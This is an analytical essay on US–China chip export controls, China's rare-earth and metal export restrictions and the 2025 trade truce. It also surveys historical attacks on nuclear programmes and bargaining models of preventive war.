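A country cut off from advanced chips needs years to build its own, but it can retaliate much sooner. In December 2022 China complained to the World Trade Organization about the American export controls issued that October, but the complaint had little practical effect. China's first real retaliation came five months later, against a single American company.

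### From one company to a ban on metals

On 21 May 2023 China's internet regulator announced that products from Micron, the American memory maker, had failed a security review. It told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them but published no technical evidence. Micron warned that it could lose about half of its sales to customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong, or somewhat more than a tenth of its worldwide revenue. Targeting Micron did China little harm because Chinese buyers could get similar memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, whereas they had no comparable substitute for Nvidia's processors.

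In August 2023, China began requiring licences to export gallium, used in radar and power electronics, and germanium, used in fibre optics and infrared lenses. China produced about 98 per cent of the world's raw gallium. Exporters have to name the final user and purpose, and the Ministry of Commerce can delay or refuse a licence without announcing a ban. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that August, but sales resumed later in the year. China imposed similar rules on graphite and antimony over the next year.

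China replaced the licences with a ban on 3 December 2024, one day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), China would in principle refuse to export to the United States any "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses) related to gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials. It also threatened legal action against anyone in a third country who passed Chinese material on to American buyers. But Reuters later found that American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico had jumped, which suggests that traders were rerouting Chinese supplies.

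Six days after the ban, China's market regulator opened an antitrust case against Nvidia. It suspected the company of breaking the terms on which China had approved its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. Those terms required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers fairly, which American export controls made difficult. The regulator announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid. An open case is useful in negotiations because the regulator can move towards a fine or take no further action.

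None of these measures had much visible effect on American policy. The United States tightened its chip limits five months after the Micron decision and kept adding restrictions through 2024.

### The rare-earth controls

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals with similar chemistry. A few go into the strongest permanent magnets, which are used in electric cars, wind turbines and the steering fins of missiles. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) required exporters to get a licence for seven rare earths. They included dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. China imposed the rules in response to the tariffs, not to US restrictions on chips, and applied them to exports to every country.

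The controls hurt foreign manufacturers within weeks. Kim, Dhir and colleagues report in *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* that Chinese exports fell sharply in April and May. Some carmakers cut production or stopped it for a time, according to the International Energy Agency's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*. The shock to magnet supplies was brief, though. RUSI (2026), a defence think tank in London, found that the controls barely reduced China's magnet exports for the full year, while exports of heavy rare-earth oxides fell, especially to Japan and the United States. Foreign magnet makers need those oxides to compete with Chinese rivals, so the pattern suits China's industrial policy as well as its diplomacy.

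On 29 September 2025 the United States issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by a listed one. China replied on 9 October with its widest controls so far. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) claimed authority over trade between foreign countries. A company outside China would need a Chinese permit to export:

- a magnet, or a part containing one, if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value;
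- a "sputtering target" that met the same test (chipmakers knock atoms off these blocks of metal to coat a wafer with a thin film);
- listed goods made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling;
- listed goods that came from China in the first place.

A Japanese company selling a $100 magnet to a German factory would have needed Beijing's permission if the magnet contained ten cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. Each seller also had to give the next buyer a declaration of the share of Chinese material, so the obligation applied all the way down the supply chain.

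The ministry would normally refuse permits for military users, buyers on its blacklists and subsidiaries in which a blacklisted company held half the shares. It would decide case by case on goods for making logic chips at 14 nm or below, for making memory chips with 256 or more layers, and for AI research with potential military uses. These rules gave Beijing potential leverage over the most advanced chip plants in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

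Much of this copied American practice. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* traces the design to two US rules, one covering foreign goods made with American technology and the other covering foreign goods with more than a minimum share of American content. That minimum is usually 25 or 10 per cent, so the Chinese threshold was far stricter. A companion notice, described in ChemRadar's *China Imposes a Series of Rare Earth Export Controls*, barred Chinese citizens from helping foreign rare-earth projects without a licence, much as the October 2022 rules had restricted American engineers in Chinese chip plants. China already had a legal basis for such controls, but Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025) calls the notice the ministry's first detailed account of how it would use its powers abroad. In a reply published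 in SMM's *Ministry of Commerce*, the ministry defended controls on rare earths as common international practice.

Nobody knows how well China could have enforced the notice. Tracing a few cents' worth of metal through several factories is hard, but a foreign company caught cheating would have risked losing its Chinese supplies. China suspended the notice on 7 November 2025, before the rules on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December, according to ChemRadar's *Announcement No. 61 of 2025 of the Ministry of Commerce* (2025).

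### Why refining matters more than mining

Rare earths are not especially rare, and several countries mine them, but China's share of production grows at each later stage. For the rare earths used in magnets, IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* puts China's 2024 share at 60 per cent of mining, 91 per cent of refining and 94 per cent of finished magnets. In 2005, China made about half of these magnets.

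Refining rare earths is difficult because they occur together in the same ore and react in almost the same way. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and mixes it with a solvent that picks up one element slightly more readily than its neighbours. One pass separates very little, so the plant repeats the step through hundreds of tanks. It then has to turn the purified oxides into metal and alloy before anyone can make a magnet. A country with a mine but no refinery has usually had to send its ore to China.

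The main American producer, MP Materials, was in this position for years. Even its mine at Mountain Pass, California, was developed with support from a Chinese company, Shenghe Resources, in 2017, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements*. The October 2025 limits on Chinese engineers targeted this kind of help. They would slow new refineries abroad even if ore were plentiful, and investors are already putting too little into refining. The IEA expects planned refining capacity in 2035 to cover about two-thirds of the rare earths that mines will produce, and planned magnet production to cover only a third.

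### The truce and its two-month extension

Trump answered the October controls by threatening an extra 100 per cent tariff. On 30 October 2025 Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea and agreed to a truce. The United States lowered tariffs and suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. China suspended its October controls and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, and promised to resume soybean purchases and act against fentanyl ingredients. The White House also announced that China would drop its investigations of American chip companies and issue general licences for rare earths. It described the licences as effectively removing every control imposed since 2023.

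That description was too generous. *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (Global Rift, 2026) notes that the April 2025 licensing requirement for seven rare earths stayed in force. So did the ban on selling dual-use goods to the American military, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

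When the one-year suspensions came due in November 2026, the two governments prolonged them for only two months.

| Measure | First suspension ran to | Now suspended to |
|---|---|---|
| China's October 2025 rare-earth controls | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |
| US Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |

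When China announced that it would extend its suspension of new rare-earth controls until January, it gave no reason for the short extension (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) gives the matching American date. The wider package included Chinese tariffs, port fees and measures against more than two dozen American companies and organizations, as well as American measures against China's maritime industry (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026).

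A longer extension may follow when Trump and Xi meet in Miami in December, but Beijing seems content to proceed in small steps. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, as saying that China's negotiators "won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once". This approach is sensible when a partner cannot make binding promises, because each side can stop if the other does. It also leaves manufacturers unsure of their supplies. The same article reports that rare-earth shipments are still far below their level before the 2025 trade war.

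China also uses its rare-earth export licences with other partners. In October 2026 its commerce ministry offered to keep easing approvals for Europe and said it hoped Europeans would help resolve licence cases involving Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026).

### Did the pressure change American chip policy?

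The best evidence of this pressure comes from the summer of 2025. In late May the United States accused China of holding back rare-earth licences and restricted sales of chip-design software to Chinese companies. It lifted those restrictions in early July, after China agreed to speed up the licences. Later that month it allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters that the decision was part of the trade deal over magnets. The *Financial Times* reported at the time that the administration had told its export-control officials to avoid tough new measures against China. The United States also suspended the Affiliates Rule, in that case as part of an explicit exchange.

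The United States had other motives for the chip sales, including the government's share of the revenue. Lutnick also argued that selling China a second-rate chip would keep its programmers attached to American technology, and Nvidia had lobbied hard for that policy. The H200 decision, five weeks after the truce, is harder to attribute to Chinese pressure. Trump presented it as good for American jobs and taxpayers, and China announced no concession in return. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the chips also suggests that it wanted other things more.

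Beijing asked for easier access to high-bandwidth memory in August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported. The memory would have helped Huawei finish its own chips. The United States did not relax that control or reopen sales of the best chipmaking tools. China's pressure over rare earths seems to have led the United States to reverse recent restrictions and delay new ones, and it probably helped persuade the United States to allow sales of the H20 chip, but it did not remove the controls that hold back Chinese chip production.

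The delay ended on 16 November 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued its rule on rented computing, a week after both governments had extended the truce. AsiaOne links the tougher line to Jensen Huang, a Trump ally, leaving Nvidia that month. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised to take necessary measures, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). But eight days after the rule came out, China extended its suspension of the gallium ban.

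Some analysts nevertheless think China is winning the exchange. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told Reuters that China had gained strategic space, including an easing of the technology embargo. Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, interviewed Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who sees export controls on both sides replacing tariffs as the main dispute. If Kennedy is right, future bargains may involve chips more directly than the 2025 truce did.

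### Have the controls made force more likely?

China can retaliate with licensing rules instead of force, and it can later adjust or reverse those rules, which it could not do with a missile strike. Having this option makes an attack less attractive. But trade restrains a state only while it expects the trade to continue. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that the danger of war is greatest when a state depends heavily on foreign supplies and expects to lose them, as Japan did after the American oil embargo of 1941.

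This danger would be most serious in Taiwan, because TSMC makes most of the advanced chips on which the American lead in AI depends. China has also long claimed the island as its territory, so it could invade both to enforce that claim and to try to seize or destroy the source of a rival's advantage.

Seizing the plants in working order would be very difficult. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because its factories need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software. Liu had an interest in discouraging an attack, but China's trouble running advanced plants without foreign engineers supports his point. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could also disable the most advanced machines remotely.

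China might still gain something by destroying the plants or blockading the island. American companies would lose chips that Chinese companies are mostly forbidden to buy, so the gap in computing power would narrow. But Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would reduce China's output by about 17 per cent in the first year and American output by about 7 per cent. China would also lose the chips it still gets from Taiwan. TSMC can make ordinary phone processors for Chinese customers, including the one Xiaomi introduced in 2025, and it makes the Nvidia chips that China buys, rents or smuggles.

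Cutting China off from TSMC gives it less reason to keep the company's Taiwanese plants safe. For this reason, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025) that the United States should let Chinese companies use TSMC while restricting chipmaking equipment more tightly. Chinese customers provided about a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2019 and about a tenth in 2024. Most of that fall followed the 2020 measures against Huawei, so the October 2022 rules cannot explain it. Thompson's proposal would also give China the chips that the controls are meant to deny it.

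These are mostly outsiders' arguments about what China ought to want. There is less evidence about what its leaders intend, and little of it concerns chips. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 allows "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if a major event would lead to secession, or if the chances of peaceful unification are exhausted. It does not list loss of access to technology. China held large military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited, and in May 2024, after a new Taiwanese president was inaugurated. Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the official Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chip controls.

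Chen Wenling, chief economist at a government-backed think tank, made a rare Chinese statement linking the two in a May 2022 speech, when she said that China must seize TSMC if the United States imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Chen was not speaking for the government or the armed forces. The United States imposed much narrower restrictions that October, and China responded with licences, investigations and subsidies. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in February 2023 that Xi had ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade.

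On this record, the controls have probably slightly reduced China's stake in peace without giving it a strong new reason to attack. That could change if China could mass-produce advanced chips while the United States still depended on Taiwan, because a war would then damage the American lead more than the Chinese industry. Huawei's current output is far below that level.

### What retaliation can achieve

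China can retaliate against American chip controls by restricting rare-earth exports. GTR's *Rare earths need financing overhaul as China threat looms* cites an IEA estimate that full use of the rare-earth controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. This is the value of the goods that depend on the materials, so actual losses would be smaller wherever companies had stocks or substitutes. Even a fraction of that would matter to an American president deciding whether to add another chip rule.

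The threat weakens as other countries prepare for it. The IEA estimates that meeting demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, which is small compared with the value of the production at risk. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. Hiru News' *China's rare earth curbs put trillions at risk, says IEA* cites IEA figures showing that China's share of refining fell from 90 per cent in 2023 to 85 per cent in 2025 and could fall to 70 per cent by 2035. Beijing has good reason to use its leverage sparingly, because each interruption helps foreign refineries find customers and public money.

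Withholding minerals also does not by itself improve China's chips. SMIC would still lack EUV machines and Huawei would still be short of memory. Retaliation could help with either problem only if the United States and its allies agreed to sell the missing equipment, and so far they have not.

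## When have states attacked a rival's technology programme?

In peacetime, states have attacked nuclear programmes more often than any other technology. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a country can make only in specialized plants, so losing one plant may set a programme back by years. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when attackers targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons.

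Most of these attacks took place during wars that had other causes. Allied commandos, bombers and saboteurs attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway from 1942 to 1944, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and American aircraft bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. The Belfer Center's 2011 policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* finds that arguably only three attacks singled out a nuclear programme: the raids in Norway and two Israeli air strikes.

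### Iraq, Syria and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Iranian aircraft had bombed it the previous September, days after Iraq invaded Iran, but did only minor damage. Israeli leaders were convinced that the reactor served a secret weapons programme. They wanted to strike before it started running, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, because bombing it later could have caused a meltdown. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. It also angered the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, whose safeguards covered the reactor.

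In 2007 Israel asked the United States to bomb a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. President George W. Bush thought the raid would be easy but feared "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning. Israel bombed the site on its own that September, before the reactor began operating. Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's leaders to avoid retaliating. They denied that the building had been a reactor and bulldozed what was left.

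Stuxnet, a malicious computer program that security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged the Iranian plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges enriched uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The program infected the controllers that set the speed. It strained the rotors by driving the centrifuges too fast and then far too slowly, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the start of 2010, probably mainly because of Stuxnet. Press investigations traced the operation to the United States and Israel, although neither government has acknowledged it.

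Israel turned to open force against Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, the day IAEA inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. The United States joined the bombing nine days later, and the campaign lasted twelve days in all. President Trump wrote afterwards that "obliteration is an accurate term" for the damage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says U.S. will bomb Pickaxe Mountain* (2026).

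The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026. Both campaigns began while Iran was negotiating with the United States over its nuclear programme, as AFP's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog* points out. The second grew into a much larger war. Iran struck targets in the Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) describes the memorandum that Trump and Iran's president signed on 17 June. Iran repeated its promise never to develop nuclear weapons, and both sides agreed that it would at least dilute its enriched uranium under inspection. They left the future of enrichment to later talks. Fighting broke out again within two weeks, and by July the two sides were trading heavy strikes, according to Sutherland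 and Cleary (2026), in *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*

As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the war is over. On 2 November, Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026) still described an unfinished "eight-month war", but the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) treats the June memorandum as having ended it. There is no nuclear agreement, and Trump said on 12 November that he did not need one.

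### Attacks that governments considered and dropped

American officials had rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but some returned to the idea when China came close to building a bomb. The options before President Kennedy included sabotage by Taiwanese agents and the use of tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was negotiating a nuclear test ban in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest.

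In an April 1964 study, State Department planners advised against attacking China's nuclear programme. They argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change the military balance enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. They also could not be sure of finding every important plant, and China could rebuild what it lost. On 15 September, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack but remained willing to explore joint action with the Soviet Union. China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected it to contain plutonium, but the fallout showed that it contained enriched uranium. A raid on the suspected plutonium plant might therefore have left the real source of the material intact.

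Five years later the Soviet Union seemed to be considering an attack of its own. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and on 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration gave no encouragement and said publicly that a major escalation would concern it deeply. Soviet leaders may have meant only to frighten China into negotiating. If so, they succeeded. Chinese leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing before border talks opened in October. China had already tested a hydrogen bomb, so this is a rare case of a government at least hinting at a peacetime attack on a nuclear-armed state.

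In both episodes the prospective attacker first sounded out another power, and Fuhrmann's survey contains several similar approaches. India sought Israel's help in attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, and the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it strike a South African plant in the 1970s. Neither attack took place, though Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a raid on Kahuta before calling it off at the last minute. A refusal doesn't always prevent an attack. Israel approached Iran in 1977 about a joint strike on Osirak and the United States in 2007 about one on al-Kibar, and it eventually struck both sites alone.

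### What makes an attack more likely?

The main statistical study of the question is Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009). They collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They then tested four explanations of what made such cases more likely.

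Whether a state attacked depended on how threatening the target looked. A state was more likely to attack, or to seriously consider it, if it had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target was highly authoritarian, or if the two governments had very different foreign policy interests. Israel bombed Iraq, which had fought against it in 1948 and 1973, but did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, although Algeria was also unfriendly and may also have wanted a bomb.

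The result for violent conflict is fairly solid. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) estimate its effect at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. An effect nearly three times its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance. Fox and colleagues reproduced the figure in 2020 from the original data and code. This confirms the calculation but does not test how the original study chose and classified its cases. Those decisions matter because attacks are rare, and a government that seriously considered one may have kept the records secret.

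More surprisingly, the study found no good evidence that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation holds states back. Yet American officials worried about the military consequences of bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994, and Indian officials feared condemnation if they struck Kahuta. The discrepancy may arise partly because the study covers considering an attack as well as making one. The likely consequences could stop a government from attacking but not from considering it.

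The finding that the threat of retaliation didn't deter attackers covers only conventional retaliation, because none of the targets in the data had nuclear weapons. The study can't show whether the threat of nuclear retaliation would deter them. The recent strikes on Iran fit the finding well. Long before the war, Fuhrmann suggested that the danger of Iran closing the Strait of Hormuz might make American officials hesitate, but they attacked anyway and Iran closed it.

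### Do lagging powers attack the leader?

In the best-known peacetime cases, the attacker was ahead in nuclear technology and wanted to keep a weaker state from catching up. The table also lists three wartime attacks, which fit this pattern less well.

| Attack | Was the attacker ahead? | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | Were the two sides already fighting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies on Germany's heavy-water supply, 1942–44 | They feared that Germany was | No | Yes |
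| Iran on Osirak, 1980 | No | No | Yes |
| Israel on Osirak, 1981 | Yes | No | No |
| Iraq on Israel's Dimona reactor, 1991 | No | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Israel on al-Kibar, 2007 | Yes | No | No |
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Yes | No | No |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Yes | No | No |

Fearon's theory of preventive war fits the peacetime attacks because the state that expected to become weaker was the leader. In 1981 Israel was much stronger than Iraq, but an Iraqi bomb would have removed much of that advantage almost at once. The United States after Sputnik and the Soviet Union after SDI were instead already behind in the technology and might have fallen further behind.

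Lagging states have sometimes thought about attacking the leader too. Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona during the 1967 crisis, and Libya wanted to bomb it in revenge for Osirak but could not persuade Iraq or the Soviet Union to help. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona in 1991, but they landed nowhere near it. This is the clearest exception to the rule that attackers avoid nuclear-armed targets, but an American-led coalition was already bombing Iraq heavily, and Iraq had less to lose than a state at peace. The Allies were also already fighting a total war when they carried out the Norwegian raids.

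Japan in 1941 is the hardest case for the pattern, because it responded to a supply cutoff by going to war with a stronger country. The United States provided about four-fifths of Japan's oil and cut it off that summer, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan had perhaps two years of stocks and was already fighting a large war in China, which the American government wanted it to abandon. Its navy also expected American shipbuilding to leave it far outmatched. Japanese leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and to attack the American fleet at Pearl Harbor so that it could not interfere. China's position after October 2022 was much less desperate. A shortage of advanced chips slows parts of its economy and the development of some future weapons, but it does not immobilize the armed forces China already has. Most of its other trade with the United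 States continued, its own chip output was rising while Japan's oil stocks were shrinking, and the American government did not ask it to give up a war. Captured oil wells, unlike captured chip plants, can also keep supplying their new owner. Both China and the United States also have nuclear weapons, which no country had in 1941.

### What did the attacks achieve?

The raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor had mixed effects, according to Braut-Hegghammer (2011). *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources to reconstruct the programme, and finds that the raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme but also forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical path. Ten years later, despite a great deal of waste, Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. Osirak was long the standard example of a successful preventive strike, because Iraq never built a bomb, but political scientists have disputed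 its success for years. Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, summarizes an early challenge by Dan Reiter of Emory University.

The Belfer Center brief, also by Braut-Hegghammer, adds that Iraq did not intend to make plutonium for weapons in Osirak. It wanted experience that it could have used later in a larger reactor free of inspections. Israel's leaders acted on a more alarming belief, and Mueller, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects beliefs to matter as much as facts in decisions about attacking AI projects. The new evidence does not prove that the raid was a mistake, because a government acquiring the skills to make plutonium may later decide to use them, and nobody can know whether Saddam Hussein would have done so without the raid. But the sources make it hard to credit the raid with ending Iraq's nuclear ambitions, which were ended by the 1991 war and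 the inspections that followed. American bombers missed some of the nuclear facilities during that war because the United States did not know they existed.

The attack on Al-Kibar looks like a clearer success. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor, though its dependence on North Korean help and the civil war that began four years later may also explain why. Stuxnet achieved less, because Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and was soon enriching more uranium than before.

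Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the result of an attack depends partly on how advanced the target's programme is. A country at an early stage may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, or fail to find a foreign supplier. A country that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster and has a new reason to want a deterrent. In her 2011 brief, she named Iran as the second kind of country and warned that an attack could speed up its path to a bomb. She also expected attacks to drive programmes into secrecy and give outsiders a false sense of security.

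Iran's programme in late 2026 supports part of that warning. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. This must have reduced how much uranium Iran could enrich. But Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since then, and the IAEA can no longer account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which would need little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

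The IAEA also does not know the exact location of the enrichment plant it had planned to visit at Isfahan, or whether the plant contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November the agency reported regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran probably keeps much of its enriched uranium. The attacks have made it harder to detect whether Iran has decided to build a bomb. None of this proves that it has, and its president denies wanting one.

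Such attacks have also left the attackers with targets that are harder to destroy. In July 2026, a year after declaring Iran's nuclear programme obliterated, Trump threatened to bomb Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz. In October CNN reported that American plans for new strikes included a very large bomb that explodes above the ground. That bomb is unlikely to do the mountain much damage, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls* (2026).

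## Why did the three lagging powers not use force?

The commitment problem gives a declining state a motive for war, but the motive must be very strong before fighting makes sense. Fearon and Powell each worked out how strong, using models in which each government knows how powerful the other is now, how powerful it will become and what it wants. Even with this information, war can break out if power shifts far enough in one step.

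### How large must the shift be?

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 a year. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, but the fighting permanently destroys a fifth of its value. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning today, so a war now is worth 56 a year to it (70 per cent of 80) and 24 a year to the rising state. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 60 to 40.

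Next year, however, the rising state's chance of winning will increase from 30 to 60 per cent. It will then expect 48 from a war and refuse to settle for less, so the declining state can keep at most 52, which is worse than the 56 it can get by fighting now. Even if the rising state gave up the whole territory for the first year, that would not make up for the permanent loss afterwards if the declining state cares enough about the future. The declining state therefore attacks, although both governments can see that a lasting 60–40 split would have been better for each of them.

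If the rising state's chance of winning went up only to 50 per cent, it would accept 40 and the peace would hold. For a state that cares almost as much about the future as the present, Powell shows that war is rational when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the rival's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. In the example d is 0.2, so the rival's chance has to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys a third of the prize, the threshold is 50 points. If war destroys half, the threshold is 100 points, and no shift can exceed that. In this model, then, no change in power justifies a war that ruins half or more of what the two sides are fighting over, as a full nuclear war surely would.

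Fearon treats the cost of war as a single payment, C, and finds that the declining state should attack when

δ × p2 − p1 > C × (1 − δ)²

Here p1 and p2 are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, and δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the declining state gives to next year compared with this one. If p1 is 0.3, p2 is 0.6 and δ is 0.9, attacking is rational for the declining state unless its losses from the war are at least 24 times the annual value of the prize. A patient state will accept very large losses because they occur once, while the benefits continue for ever. Powell's version suits nuclear war better, since much of the damage would be permanent.

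### A simple attack-or-wait calculation

Both of these models treat the power shift as certain and leave out remedies such as racing. The calculation below adds doubt and remedies. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. An attack beats the alternatives when

P × V × (s − a) > r × K

- P is the chance that the rival's lead proves ruinous.
- V is the loss if it does.
- s is the share of that loss that an attack would remove.
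- a is the share that racing or countermeasures would remove.
- r is the chance that an attack brings nuclear retaliation.
- K is the cost of that retaliation.

Let P be 0.2, V 100, s 0.5, a 0.4, r 0.1 and K 500. The left side is 0.2 × 100 × (0.5 − 0.4), or 2. The right side is 0.1 × 500, or 50, so the attacker would lose 25 times what it gained. A state with no peaceful remedy would gain only 20 even if its attack removed the whole danger.

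The risk of retaliation affects this result most, but the peaceful remedies matter too. If the rival has few weapons that can get through, so that K is only 50, the right side falls to 5. That is still more than 2, and attacking remains a mistake because racing works nearly as well. If there are also no peaceful remedies, so that a is 0, the left side rises to 10 and the attack becomes worthwhile. A state can therefore have good reason for restraint even when deterrence is weak, provided it has another way to deal with the threat.

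Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues describes three ways to avert an attack on an AI programme: protecting the programme, which lowers s; threatening punishment, which raises r or K; and reassuring the rival, which lowers P.

Several separate doubts can also lower P. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive lead is possible, that the leader is on course to get one, or that the leader would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If Soviet leaders had given SDI an even chance on each point, P would have been 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.13.

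One weakness of the calculation is that it treats a one-in-five chance of losing 100 the same as a one-in-fifty chance of losing 1,000, while leaders may not. In the bargaining model of *Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* (2022), power shifts that are less probable but more extreme are the most dangerous. This result depends on the model alone, because the article's historical evidence, on major powers between 1816 and 1992, concerns a separate finding about interest rates.

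The calculation also leaves out conventional war, lost trade and diplomatic isolation, which all count against attacking, and the money that racing costs, which counts in favour. It omits the option of sabotaging a rival's laboratory while continuing to race. Sabotage is harder to rule out than open attack. With the numbers above, an operation that removed half the danger would be worth trying if the chance of nuclear retaliation were below one in 250.

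### What each power faced

American, Soviet and Chinese leaders faced very different values of these terms.

| | United States, 1957 | Soviet Union, 1983 | China, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Safety of its bombers and cities from missile attack; prestige | Ability to retaliate after an American first strike | Computing power for AI, industry and future weapons |
| Speed of the loss | Two to five years, by estimates at the time | More than a decade | Supplies stopped within weeks; military effects would take years |
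| Peaceful remedies | Good: bombers on alert, missiles already in development | Good: decoys, better missiles, anti-satellite weapons, arms talks | Partial: domestic chips, smuggling, rented computers, pressure over minerals |
| Could an attack remove the capability? | Perhaps, but only through all-out nuclear war | No, because it was still a research programme | No; force could destroy Taiwanese plants but would not give China their chips |
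| Risk of nuclear retaliation | Limited for American cities, severe for European allies | Extreme | High after an attack on the United States; uncertain in a war over Taiwan |

None of the three had a target like Osirak, a single building whose loss would set the rival back by years. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticize the standard theory of preventive war for not specifying how fighting solves the commitment problem. A defeated rival that keeps its engineers can start again, and its promises are no more binding than before. To end the danger for good, the attacker would have to conquer the rival or weaken it for decades.

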